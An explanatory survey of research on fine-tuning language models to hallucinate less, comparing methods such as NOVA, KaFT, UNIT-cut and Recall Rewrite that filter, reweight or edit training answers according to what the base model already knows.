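Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so a checker can examine the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) start from such a model rather than a base model. They leave its reasoning unchanged and teach it to label each step as reliable or unreliable. In the training data, a step is reliable if web search supports a large enough share of its claims to reach a chosen threshold, and unreliable otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to drop or tone down whatever came from unreliable steps. The model trains on the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer together.

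In a sample of 1,000 training answers, rewriting raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. About a fifth of the claims in the rewritten answers still lacked support, partly because a step can pass the check even when some of its claims are unsupported.

Luo and colleagues tested the trained models on five sets of factual prompts. Their score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to a fixed target. The average score rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B. When they randomly switched labels from unreliable to reliable, the answers became longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter.

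For the three Qwen3 models, the complete method also shortened the final answers by 56% to 63%. The score doesn't reflect all of the content lost, because supported claims beyond the target don't raise it.

### What a checker can and cannot establish

A checker catches false beliefs that the model states consistently, which a test based only on the model's own answers can't do. If Qwen3-4B-Base wrote in a draft that dark matter makes up 27% of all matter, a checker with the right passage would reject the claim, and fine-tuning would not reinforce the mistake. But the checker only deletes the claim and doesn't add the correct figure, 85%. The false belief remains in the weights, so the model may still state it when a user asks.

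The checker also needs a reference to check drafts against. HALT uses gold answers and Wikipedia articles. For its reasoning tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues used only datasets with step-by-step solutions, because the solutions made the checker significantly more accurate. Many ordinary questions, such as how to settle a dispute with a neighbour, have no such reference.

If the search finds no support for a true claim, the claim gets the same label as a false one. Amatya and colleagues measured how often this happens with VeriScore, the checking procedure that Luo and colleagues used. Two people independently labelled 300 claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore's label was correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Filtering a training set this way should leave few false claims, but it will also remove many true ones.

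Checking against Wikipedia alone makes the losses larger. For biographies, Amatya and colleagues found that passages from the subject's own Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. Evidence Rewrite searches five pages per claim, so it may lose less. But it could still delete facts that a base model learned from the manual for niche software, because Wikipedia doesn't cover them.

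A confirmed claim can also be a lucky guess. Suppose a model doesn't know when 300 botanists were born and picks one of 30 plausible years for each. About ten guesses will be right, and the checker will confirm them. This does little harm, because the other 290 training answers omit the year. Guessing nationality from a surname does more harm. If that works for 200 of the 300, the training set will contain 200 correct guesses and teach the model to guess this way.

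*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) argues that a model that correctly answers even one of several rewordings of a question has very probably learned the fact, because a lucky guess is unlikely. Someone who knows only that the capital of France is a city, for example, still has thousands of cities to choose from. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) treats a single answer as too noisy to establish whether a model knows something. It uses eight answers per question and separates facts the model gets right at least once from facts it gets right every time.

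The two positions are compatible, since a model can store a fact that it rarely recalls. For fine-tuning, reliable recall is the more useful test. If a model gives the right birth year once in eight attempts and a wrong one otherwise, it may well have the year stored, but training it to state the year confidently will produce mostly wrong answers. HALT and Evidence Rewrite can't distinguish this case from a fact the model always gets right, because each checks whether claims are true only in the one draft it uses.

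## Selecting the human demonstrations a model already knows

Developers can sample several answers from the base model and use them to filter a training set, keeping only the human demonstrations whose answers the model would probably have given anyway. Those answers stay as written, so no second model has to rewrite them.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) select demonstrations the model already knows using a method called NOVA, described in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*. They tested it on Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4, two versions of a collection of about 52,000 short instructions. OpenAI's models wrote the gold answers in both (GPT-4 wrote those in Alpaca-GPT4), but the selection would work the same way on human answers.

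### How NOVA scores a demonstration

The base model first answers each prompt ten times, and NOVA measures how much the answers vary. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. NOVA takes the list that the model's last layer produces at the end of each answer and treats it as a point in a space with d dimensions (4,096 for Llama-3-8B). Answers with similar meanings should lie close together.

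Write e₁ to e_K for the K points and μ for their average. Their covariance matrix describes how they spread out:

Cov = 1/(K − 1) × ∑ᵢ (eᵢ − μ)(eᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The spread score for a prompt q is the entropy of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with this covariance:

F_ins(q) = ½ log det(Cov) + (d/2)(log 2π + 1) = ½ ∑ⱼ log λⱼ + (d/2)(log 2π + 1)

The λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the matrix, which measure the variance along each independent direction. Tightly clustered answers give small eigenvalues and a low score. The last term is the same for every prompt.

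Si and colleagues print the sum without the logarithm, and this may not be just a typo. They say that the score approaches the constant term when the model knows the subject, which is true only without the logarithm. Ten points can vary along at most nine independent directions, so nearly all of the 4,096 eigenvalues are zero, and zero has no logarithm. The correct formula, which includes the logarithm, therefore needs an adjustment that the paper doesn't mention, and it isn't clear which version produced the results.

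Consistent answers can still disagree with the gold answer, so NOVA also measures agreement. A small model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another compares the ten answers in pairs. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. The model then compares the gold answer with every sampled answer in the same way. If group m has k_m answers, of which k′_m match the gold answer, NOVA assigns the gold answer to the group with the highest k′_m/k_m. The agreement score for gold answer r is that group's share of all the answers:

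F_res(r) = k_target / K

Suppose the question is when a botanist was born, and five answers give 1874, three give 1871 and two give 1880. The gold answer is 1874. The comparison model correctly labels four of the five 1874 answers as matches but misses one because of its wording. The 1874 group still has the highest match rate, 4/5 against zero for the others, so the score is that group's share of all ten answers, 5/10 = 0.5. Grouping corrects the error, since counting matches directly would have given 0.4. A gold answer of 1871 would score 0.3, and one of 1869 would score 0 because it would match no group.

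NOVA combines the two scores into one measure of familiarity:

F_familiarity(q, r) = F_res(r) / F_ins(q)

The paper prints q and r the wrong way round here. A high value means the model answers consistently and agrees with the gold answer. The division makes sense only if F_ins is positive, which the version with the logarithm doesn't guarantee.

Another small model rates the quality of each demonstration. It was trained on 3,751 Alpaca demonstrations that language experts had revised. NOVA ranks the whole collection by familiarity and by quality, averages each demonstration's two ranks, and keeps the top 5%, 10% or 15%.

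### How much of the gain comes from using less data

Si and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the selected demonstrations and used it to write 500 biographies. They compared NOVA with three other selection methods (IFD, CaR and Nuggets), none of which tests the model's knowledge of the gold answer. The table gives FActScores, with the average number of claims per biography in brackets.

| Training data | Alpaca | Alpaca-GPT4 |
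|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.4 (17.1) | 41.9 (32.0) |
| Best 5% by IFD | 48.1 (21.0) | 46.7 (39.2) |
| Best 5% by CaR | 47.9 (16.2) | 46.9 (41.1) |
| Best 5% by Nuggets | 48.2 (18.3) | 47.2 (42.3) |
| Best 5% by NOVA | 50.3 (17.9) | 50.5 (33.8) |
| Best 10% by NOVA | 46.8 (18.4) | 48.1 (32.3) |
| Best 15% by NOVA | 45.9 (18.7) | 46.9 (32.1) |

Training on only the 5% of demonstrations that NOVA ranked highest, instead of all of them, raised the score by about eight points on each dataset. No model refused, and the biographies became slightly longer, so refusals and brevity can't explain the improvement. The number of correct claims per biography also rose, from roughly seven to nine on Alpaca and from 13 to 17 on Alpaca-GPT4.

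But most of the improvement also appeared with methods that ignore what the model knows. One of them, Nuggets, gained 5.8 points on Alpaca and 5.3 on Alpaca-GPT4, compared with 7.9 and 8.6 for NOVA. That leaves NOVA two to three points ahead, and its score on Alpaca-GPT4 varied from 49.2 to 51.2 depending on which model compared answers. On that dataset, Nuggets also produced longer biographies with more correct claims, about 20 each, so NOVA's higher score may partly reflect its biographies being shorter.

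Training on less data could help by itself. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unknown facts slowly, so a shorter run leaves less time to learn them. Three passes through 5% of the collection take about 490 training steps, compared with about 9,750 for all of it. Scores fell for all four methods as the selection grew from 5% to 15%, which fits this explanation, although NOVA's larger selections also contain answers that are less familiar to the model.

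Si and colleagues didn't test a random 5% of the data, which would have shown how much using less data contributes. The closest comparison is the 5% chosen by quality rating alone, which scored only 43.7 on Alpaca-GPT4. That suggests using less data has a small effect, unless high-quality answers contain more expert detail and so do more harm than random ones.

NOVA gave mixed results when Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, ran it as a comparison for their own method, using different training data and a different quality scorer from the original study. The average over three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.4 for Qwen3-4B and from 73.0 to 74.9 for Qwen3-8B, but fell from 71.5 to 67.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. The tests supply reference passages, so they measure how well a model uses a text more than what it recalls. Even so, the four-point drop on Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to the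 model Si and colleagues used, suggests that the gains depend on the setup.

### What familiarity selects

The quality rating has a large effect on what the trained model can do. These are the results on Alpaca-GPT4, with instruction-following measured by MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers (shown here out of 100):

| Training data | Biographies | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
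| Everything | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| 5% by quality | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| 5% by familiarity | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| 5% by both (NOVA) | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Selecting by familiarity alone gave the most accurate biographies but scored 16 points lower on MT-Bench than the full method. Si and colleagues don't report how long these biographies were, so some of the extra accuracy may come from shorter answers.

The published examples suggest why the model became worse at following instructions. The most familiar demonstration in Alpaca was a request for the opposite of "assured", with the answer "Doubtful". The least familiar was a request for five songs for a summer night's party. A model may know all five songs and still pick different ones each time, so the familiarity score partly measures how many good answers a prompt allows. When the ranking also included quality, the lowest-ranked demonstration was advice on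 impressing a customer, which contains hardly any facts a model could fail to know. A training set chosen by familiarity alone will tend to consist of easy questions with short, fixed answers, which gives the model little practice at harder or more open requests.

### Keeping conflicting demonstrations but giving them less weight

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, because there is one right answer and a model's choice is easy to compare with it. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, used them to separate the effect of unknown answers from the effect of practice at answering. They built three training sets in each of four fields (medicine, history, engineering and law):

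- questions the base model got right, with the correct answers
- questions it got wrong, with the correct answers
- the same questions it got wrong, with the model's own wrong answers

Training on questions the model got right gave the best results, with accuracy 11 to 15 points higher, on average, than training on correct answers the model didn't know. The questions it got right may have been easier, but difficulty can't explain the gap between the other two sets, which pair the same questions with either the correct answers or the model's own wrong ones. Accuracy was 5 to 10 points higher after training on the wrong answers.

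The damage also shrank when Ren and colleagues wrote the missing facts into the prompt. Average accuracy across three models rose from 35.6% to 42.8%, presumably because the models could learn how to answer without supplying the facts themselves.

However, a mixture of corrected and uncorrected answers usually did better than either alone, so complete agreement with the model's beliefs was not the best policy. Models also tended to score higher when training changed their ranking of the answer options less, so Ren and colleagues concluded that good fine-tuning keeps a model's knowledge consistent. The correlation was moderate, and for Llama-2 7B it was not statistically significant. It also doesn't show that consistency causes the higher scores, since any training that damages a model will both change its rankings and lower its accuracy.

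If some conflicting demonstrations are useful, dropping them all is wasteful. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *KaFT*, keep them but reduce their influence. For each of 10,178 medical exam questions, they shuffled the answer options into ten different orders and sampled ten answers for each order. The share of the 100 answers that are correct shows how well the model knows the fact. They then divided the questions into four equal groups by this share, and each group received a weight R: 0.1 for the least known, 0.5 for the next and 1 for the two best known. Training minimises the weighted loss

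L = −∑ᵢ Rᵢ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ, oᵢ)

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer aᵢ, given question qᵢ and options oᵢ. (The paper omits the minus sign.) A demonstration with weight 0.1 pulls on the model a tenth as hard as one with weight 1.

The table shows average accuracy on six medical tests. "Relabel" means replacing the correct answers in the least-known quarter with the model's own.

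| Model | No training | Equal weights | Drop least-known quarter | Relabel it | KaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.3 | 46.6 | 48.2 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 63.9 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 54.2 | 54.6 | 55.3 | 55.6 | 56.0 |
| Llama3-3B | 45.3 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 48.3 |

KaFT scored highest for every model, but it beat dropping the least-known quarter by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. That gain may not come from keeping those questions, because KaFT also halves the weight of the next quarter, which the comparison leaves at full weight. Better evidence that keeping some of them helps comes from a separate experiment, where adding a random quarter of the least-known questions back to the other three groups could improve on dropping them all. Relabelling beat dropping for two models and did worse for the other two, so a model's own wrong answers seem to have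 little value beyond replacing harmful ones.

After training only on the least-known quarter, Llama3-8B correctly answered just 25% of the questions that the base model had almost always got right, about the same as random guessing among four options. The multiple-choice format probably makes the drop worse, because the model practises only on questions where its own judgement doesn't help it find the answer. Training on the second-best-known quarter worked better than training on any other single quarter, including the best-known, perhaps because a model learns little from questions it always gets right.

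Zhong and colleagues also report that KaFT reduces hallucination, but they measured how well models spot hallucinations in supplied text, not how often models produce their own. None of the KaFT experiments involved training on long answers.

*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, adapts the idea to free-text medical answers. It samples ten answers and counts how many imply the gold answer. The gold answer doesn't have to imply the sampled one, so a sampled answer can add details and still match, which NOVA's two-way test doesn't allow. But the sampled answer must still imply everything in the gold answer, so a single detail the model doesn't know is enough to prevent a match. The paper reports average gains of up to 2.6 points on medical questions.

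### One unknown detail can cost a whole answer

In the dark matter demonstration, Becker and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base knew seven of the factual claims in the gold answer and lacked only the figure of 85%. A sampled answer that gives 27% contradicts the gold answer, and one that gives no figure doesn't imply it. Under NOVA's test, the gold answer would therefore match no group and score zero for agreement. Training would probably lose a good definition along with the figure.

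A filter that required every claim to be known would discard long answers most often. In the Open Assistant data, Becker and colleagues classified about 13% of all claims as unknown. If these were scattered at random, an answer with three claims would have a 66% chance of containing no unknown ones, but an answer with 20 claims would have only a 6% chance. Unknown claims cluster in certain answers, so the filter would discard fewer answers than random scattering implies. Even so, excluding the answers that their method turned into refusals, only 1,127 of 3,165 (36%) contained no unknown claim. The filter would discard the other 64%, even though the model knew most of their content.

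NOVA is less strict because it ranks demonstrations instead of requiring every claim to pass, but the demonstrations that rank high enough for training keep any unknown details they contain. KaFT has a similar limitation because it weights each answer as a whole, so it can't reduce training on an answer's unknown claims without also reducing training on the known ones. Deleting only the unknown claims would avoid this trade-off, but it requires testing each claim separately.

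## Removing unknown claims from human answers

One demonstration in LIMA, a collection of carefully written human answers, cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for the claim that glial cells in the brain migrate. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how far human answers can go beyond what a base model has learned. A model may well have learned that the cells migrate but not who published on them in 2009. Editing the answer claim by claim can remove the citation while keeping the statement about migration.

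Such editing also has an advantage over self-written answers, because every claim that stays in the training answer came from a person, who was probably right, and passed a test of the base model's knowledge. Wu and colleagues test this knowledge using the probabilities the model gives to the words in the answer, while Becker and colleagues ask the model questions about each claim.

### Measuring how sure the model is of each word

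Wu and colleagues' method, UNIT-cut, relies on claim-conditioned probability (CCP). Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) developed this measure in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* to find errors in a model's own writing.

A low probability for the next word in a text doesn't always mean that the model lacks the fact. After "She graduated in", the model may spread its probability over several words for three reasons:

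- It could continue with a different kind of fact, such as the year instead of the subject.
- It has several words for the same thing, such as "painting" and "art".
- It has no settled answer and splits its probability between "painting", "acting" and "sculpture".

Only the last of these suggests a gap in the model's knowledge, and CCP tries to isolate it. For each word in a claim, the method takes the K words that the model considers likeliest at that position. A small comparison model then decides whether the text ending in each alternative implies the original text, contradicts it or does neither. Write xⱼ for the word in the text and x_<ⱼ for everything before it. M is the set of alternatives that imply the original, and CT contains those plus the alternatives that contradict it. Then

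CCP(xⱼ) = ∑_{x ∈ M} P(x | x_<ⱼ) ÷ ∑_{x ∈ CT} P(x | x_<ⱼ)

In words, CCP looks only at alternatives that would state the same kind of fact, and gives the share of their probability that goes to the right meaning. Here is a calculation for "She graduated in painting", with invented probabilities:

| Next word | Probability | Compared with "painting" | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| painting | 0.30 | same meaning | M and CT |
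| art | 0.10 | same meaning | M and CT |
| acting | 0.15 | contradicts it | CT only |
| sculpture | 0.05 | contradicts it | CT only |
| 1998 | 0.25 | different kind of fact | neither |

CCP is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. The plain probability of "painting" is 0.30, which would greatly understate the model's confidence in the subject.

The uncertainty of a whole claim C combines the values for its words:

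U(C) = 1 − ∏_{j ∈ C} CCP(xⱼ)

Words such as "the" and "of" count as 1, so they have no effect. If the model's confidence in every other word in the example is also 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.33.

UNIT-cut calculates U for every claim in the training set and deletes the most uncertain quarter, those above the 75th percentile. (Becker and colleagues describe the same rule in reverse, as keeping claims with a high CCP.) Another language model then receives the prompt and the remaining claims, in their original order, and writes a fluent answer from them. An answer that loses no claims stays the same, and one that loses them all becomes an apology with no information.

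Wu and colleagues chose the 75th percentile as the cutoff for simplicity, so the method always deletes a quarter of the claims, regardless of how many are known to the model. It would delete many known claims if 95% were known, and would leave many unknown ones in the training data if only half were. CCP ranks claims by uncertainty but provides no natural threshold for classifying a claim as unknown.

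### Why wording and position affect the score

Becker and colleagues object that CCP depends on a claim's phrasing and its position in the answer. Every probability in the formula is conditional on the text before the word, and in a human answer that text contains facts the model didn't generate. Suppose an answer states that a botanist died in 1940 at age 66, and then gives 1874 as the year of birth. A model that had no information about this botanist could calculate 1874 from the age and year of death, so the claim might pass. If the answer gave the year of birth first, the same claim would probably fail.

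Wu and colleagues describe a similar problem with reasoning. If an exercise defines a as 2 + 2 and b as a + 1, a solution that wrongly gives a as 3 would naturally give b as 4. CCP may flag the first step but pass the second, because the second follows from the mistake. Wu and colleagues therefore apply CCP only to answers that provide information. Becker and colleagues, who reran UNIT-cut with the original code, applied it to every prompt.

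CCP is also harder to apply to human wording. Fadeeva and colleagues designed it for text that the model had written itself, in which each word is always one of the model's own likely choices. A human writer may pick a word that isn't among the K alternatives. If none of the alternatives means the same as that word and at least one contradicts it, CCP is zero and the claim looks completely unknown. An unusual turn of phrase could cause this as easily as an unfamiliar fact.

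UNIT-cut is also more likely to delete long claims, because each extra informative word can only raise U. A claim with ten informative words, each with a CCP of 0.97, has a U of 0.26, while a claim with a single informative word at 0.80 has a U of 0.20. UNIT-cut would delete the long claim first, even though each of its informative words has a higher CCP than the one in the short claim.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) compared CCP with several newer measures on the output of 16 models in four European languages, and CCP was still the best overall. But even at strict settings, which catch at most a fifth of the false claims, only 69% of the claims it flagged were false on average. In one answer with nine claims, the only error was a price of $1,699, but CCP also flagged several correct claims.

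Dentan and colleagues' own measure replaces the comparison model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Numbers such as "699" and "499" tend to appear near the same words, which suggests that one could replace the other and change the fact. "An" and "the" tend to appear near different words, so a model that splits its probability between them is only choosing a wording. The measure reached 78% at the same strict settings and ran at least eight times as fast, though it came slightly behind CCP overall. They tested it on detecting false claims in finished answers. A filter for training data has to find unknown claims in human text instead, and the two measures might rank differently there.

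### Keeping every claim and adding a note

Cutting claims can remove details that the writer deliberately included. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried UNIT-ref, which keeps the whole human answer and appends a note about its uncertain claims, identified with the same threshold. The note lists up to ten claims. If there are more, it warns that most of the answer is uncertain, and if there are none, it expresses confidence in the whole answer. For example, an answer about Paris might give the city's population as two million and end with a note that the model isn't sure of this figure.

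The unknown claims stay in the training answers, so there is no reason to expect the model's own answers to contain fewer errors. Wu and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy or informativeness when they scored the answers without the notes. Any benefit has to come from the notes, which readers could use to decide what to check.

They measured how well the notes pick out errors with balanced accuracy:

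½ × (share of false claims that the note lists + share of true claims that it leaves out)

A model that never flags anything scores 50%, and so does one that flags claims at random. Wu and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and training data, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Scores ranged from 49% to 55%, averaging 53% on biographies and 52% on WildHalu. A model would score 55% if, for example, it flagged 25% of false claims and 15% of true ones. A reader who relied on its flags would miss most of the errors and waste effort on correct claims.

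The models did learn part of the task. When Wu and colleagues used the CCP threshold, rather than whether claims were true, to decide which claims belonged in the notes, balanced accuracy was between 57% and 72%. The larger problem is that CCP tracks errors weakly. The researchers calculated the uncertainty of every claim in the models' answers and searched for the threshold that best separated true claims from false ones. Even then, balanced accuracy averaged about 62% and never exceeded 66%. Better training on the notes could therefore close only part of the gap.

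This ceiling is less damaging for UNIT-cut because a training filter has to identify unknown claims, whereas a note is useful to a reader only if it identifies false ones. When a model is consistently wrong about something, its claim will be false but its uncertainty will be low. Such cases lower the ceiling, but they don't show that CCP has misjudged what the model believes. UNIT-cut improved factual accuracy in tests by Wu and colleagues and in tests by Becker and colleagues.

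### Asking the model about each claim

Becker and colleagues developed Recall Rewrite alongside Evidence Rewrite. It tests a claim by asking the base model about it in separate questions, so the rest of the human answer can't give the fact away. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, acts as the teacher and does everything except answer the questions:

1. List the claims. The teacher imagines a student with common sense but no specialised knowledge, and lists everything the student would have to learn in order to write the gold answer. This includes knowledge that the answer relies on without stating it. Claims that require no such knowledge, such as opinions or inferences from the prompt, automatically count as known.
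2. Write questions. The teacher writes five questions about each remaining claim. Each question has to make sense alone and must not hint at the answer, and a correct reply has to contain everything in the claim.
3. Answer them. The base model answers each question twice, which gives ten answers per claim.
4. Judge the answers. An answer entails the claim if it states every part of it, and contradicts the claim if it conflicts with any part. Otherwise it is unrelated.
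5. Classify the claim as known or unknown from these judgements.
6. Rewrite the gold answer. The teacher makes the smallest edits that stop the answer from stating or implying an unknown claim. If too little is left to answer the prompt, it writes a refusal.

Recall Rewrite does this for every prompt, not just the fact-seeking ones.

The fifth step follows a simple rule. For question j, let eⱼ be the number of answers that entail the claim and dⱼ the number that contradict it. The claim is known if

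|{j : eⱼ ≥ 1}| ≥ 2 and |{j : dⱼ ≥ 1}| ≤ 2

The vertical bars denote the number of questions that meet the condition inside them. So at least two of the five questions must get an answer that entails the claim, and at most two may get an answer that contradicts it. Becker and colleagues require two entailing answers in case one question accidentally reveals the fact. They allow some contradictions because a vague question can have several correct answers, and the judge may mark a correct answer as a contradiction if it differs from the claim.

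Suppose the claim is that a botanist was born in 1874, and the base model gives these (invented) answers:

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Entails the claim | Contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1874 | 1874 | yes | no |
| 2 | 1874 | 1871 | yes | yes |
| 3 | no year | no year | no | no |
| 4 | no year | 1874 | yes | no |
| 5 | 1880 | 1871 | no | yes |

The model's answer entails the claim for three questions and contradicts it for two, so the claim counts as known and stays in the training answer. The model gave the right year in only four of its ten answers. If it had also given a wrong year for question 3, the claim would have counted as unknown.

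### How much of the human answers survived

Becker and colleagues applied Recall Rewrite to 3,467 Open Assistant demonstrations, separately for two small base models. The teacher found 64,301 claims in the gold answers, an average of 18.5 per answer, and classified 39,853 of them as requiring knowledge.

| | Qwen 3 4B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims requiring knowledge that stayed | 31,654 (79.4%) | 32,168 (80.7%) |
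| Claims requiring knowledge that failed | 8,199 (20.6%) | 7,685 (19.3%) |
| Answers that became refusals | 302 | 292 |

These shares can vary with the model, whereas UNIT-cut always removes a quarter. They were similar for the two models here, perhaps because neither is large.

Most answers changed little. For Qwen 3 4B, answers that didn't become refusals shrank from an average of 18.5 claims to 16.5, and the median answer kept 97% of its characters. In the answers that refusals replaced, 61% of the claims that required knowledge had tested as known, so replacing the whole answer discarded many claims that could have been kept.

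When the procedure works as intended, the edit is small. A human volunteer had answered the tongue-twister about how much wood a woodchuck would chuck by noting that groundhogs eat up to a pound of vegetation a day and concluding that the answer was a pound of wood. When asked how much a groundhog eats, the base model contradicted the volunteer's figure in all ten answers, as it had with the dark matter figure. The teacher replaced the pound with "a modest amount" in both places and left the joke intact. Nobody tested the new claim, but the edited answer no longer trains the model to state a precise figure it doesn't know.

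### Known claims lost to poor questions and strict judging

Becker and colleagues also published cases where the procedure failed. One prompt asked for the capital of Poland in 1640. The gold answer was Warsaw, with a note that the city became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. A separate claim that Warsaw was the capital had already passed, so the note added only the year. The base model gave that year in nine of its ten answers.

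The claim failed anyway, because all five questions asked for the city as well as the year. Three answers, each to a different question, named Lwów, Kraków or Lublin instead of Warsaw. The other seven answers entailed the claim. Every question had at least one entailing answer, but three also had a contradicting answer, and the rule allows only two such questions, so the teacher deleted the sentence about 1596.

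A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed with only four answers entailing it and none contradicting it. Its questions named Kraków as the old capital, which made that wrong answer less likely. Requiring every question to cover the whole claim probably makes such accidents more common, since a model can fail a compound question on a part that another claim already tests.

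The rule also counts questions instead of answers, so how the errors are spread across questions can matter more than how often the model is right. The Warsaw claim failed with seven entailing answers and three contradictions. Another claim could pass with two entailing answers and four contradictions if the two entailing answers came from different questions and the four contradictions came from only two questions.

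Strict judging also removes known claims. A prompt asked whether the model knew of ChatGPT, and one of the claims behind the gold answer was that a large language model learns to process and generate human language. In eight of its ten answers, the base model said this of "language models" or "natural language processing models". The judge marked all eight as unrelated because they lacked the word "large". The other two answers entailed the claim, but it was still removed. Both must have answered the same question, since entailing answers to two different questions would have been enough for the claim to pass.

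Two counts from Becker and colleagues suggest how common such losses are. Of the 8,199 claims that Qwen 3 4B failed, 392 (4.8%) had at least six entailing answers, like the Warsaw claim. Another 1,575 (19.2%) failed without a single contradiction, like the claim about language models. No claim is in both groups, because six entailing answers must come from at least three questions, and a claim with that much support can fail only through contradictions. Together the groups make up about 24% of the removals. A substantial share of the deleted claims may therefore have been known, though not all of these removals were mistakes, since a model that doesn't know something may give vague answers that contradict nothing.

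### Mistakes in the rewriting

Even when the test classifies the claims correctly, the teacher can damage the answer by removing claims that passed. In the ChatGPT demonstration, only the general claim about language models failed. The original answer also listed what ChatGPT could do, such as translating text and answering questions. Every claim in that list passed, but the teacher dropped the whole sentence, leaving a reply that mentions only OpenAI and the GPT-3 architecture.

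Deleting facts can also leave an answer that makes no sense. One volunteer had replied to the lyric "What is love? Baby don't hurt me" by asking whether the user wanted to know more about Haddaway's 1993 song. The base model didn't know the singer or the year, so the teacher removed both, along with the title. The training answer is now an offer to tell the user more about "the song", with nothing to identify which song it is.

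Code is particularly hard to edit this way. In one demonstration, a programmer asked for help with an error in a Rust program. The gold answer included a short function built around a "match" expression, which selects a result by comparing a value with several patterns. The teacher's list included the claim that all branches of such an expression must produce the same type of value, which the base model's answers contradicted too often. The gold answer never stated this rule, so the teacher had no sentence to delete and instead rewrote the function as a chain of "if" and "else".

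The new function gives the same results as the old one. It also depends on a very similar rule, since Rust also requires matching types in the branches of an "if" expression that returns a value. The edit therefore changed the code without removing the knowledge it required. UNIT-cut avoids this problem because it checks only claims that the answer states, so it can't detect unstated knowledge that the model lacks.

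Some of the refusals have no good explanation. One prompt stated that all pizzas are food and that the user had eaten no food that day, then asked whether the user had eaten any pizza. The gold answer correctly said no. Every claim in it passed the test, but the teacher still replaced it with a refusal for lack of information. In 7 of the 302 refusals, the teacher replaced an answer whose claims had all passed. In 114 of the 302, the model had failed no more than a quarter of the claims that required knowledge, and 64 of those 114 answers contained code.

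One failed claim could turn a training answer into a refusal. This happened with a request for a Python program to generate Tribonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three. The model failed one of 16 claims, that the positions in the sequence are whole numbers starting from zero. Its contradicting answers started the count at one or extended the sequence to negative positions, both legitimate conventions. The original program would have worked unchanged. Other refusals replaced a joke and a drawing of a cat made from text characters.

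Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding refusals when no claim has failed. That would fix the pizza answer and six others, but not the Tribonacci program. A better safeguard would be to keep the original answer whenever the failed claims don't affect what the user asked for, though the teacher would again have to judge whether they do.

### Whether failure to recall means not knowing

Recall Rewrite treats a claim as unknown if the base model can't reproduce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* measures how often this confuses a missing fact with one that the model has stored but can't retrieve, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model has stored a fact, the study gives it the original text up to the point where the fact appears, then has it continue the text or answer a question. A fact counts as stored if most of the model's gradable answers are right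 on at least one of these tasks.

The standard for knowing a fact is much stricter. The model must answer four questions correctly without the original text, again in most of its attempts. Two direct questions ask for the item that comes second in the source, and two reverse questions ask for the item that comes first. For example, a direct question would ask where the band Oasis played its first show, and a reverse question would ask which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

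By these definitions, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they still failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Failures were most common for obscure facts and reverse questions. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages, but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had stored.

A failed recall test more often means that the fact is missing in a small base model than in a large one. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Researchers have so far used Recall Rewrite on models with four and seven billion parameters, which probably lacked many of the claims that failed the test. On a leading model, the same test would mostly remove facts the model has stored.

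It is unclear whether to remove facts that the model recalls unreliably. Training on answers that state these facts may encourage guessing, but it might also make the facts easier to recall. In the KaFT experiments, the second-best-known group of questions made better training material than the best-known group, which suggests that some unreliably recalled facts are worth keeping. However, those questions were multiple-choice, and nobody has run the equivalent test on single claims in long answers.

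The direction of a question also affects whether a model can recall a fact. GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of direct questions about facts it had stored, but only 74% of reverse ones. In the "Dear Prudence" demonstration, Qwen3-4B-Base always identified the Beatles as the song's performers, but never named the song when given the lyrics. It might have done better if asked to quote the lyrics, but that would have been the wrong test because the user had supplied the lyrics and wanted the title. A fair question has to run in the same direction as the prompt. Recall Rewrite doesn't guarantee this because its instructions only require questions that make sense without the prompt.

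Rewording the questions made less difference. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compared questions that stayed close to the Wikipedia text with more natural versions and found no significant effect in 104 tests. Those tests compared overall performance, so for a particular fact, a model could still answer one version and miss the other. But the result suggests that asking five questions helps mainly by protecting against a badly written one, which the Warsaw case shows is a real risk.

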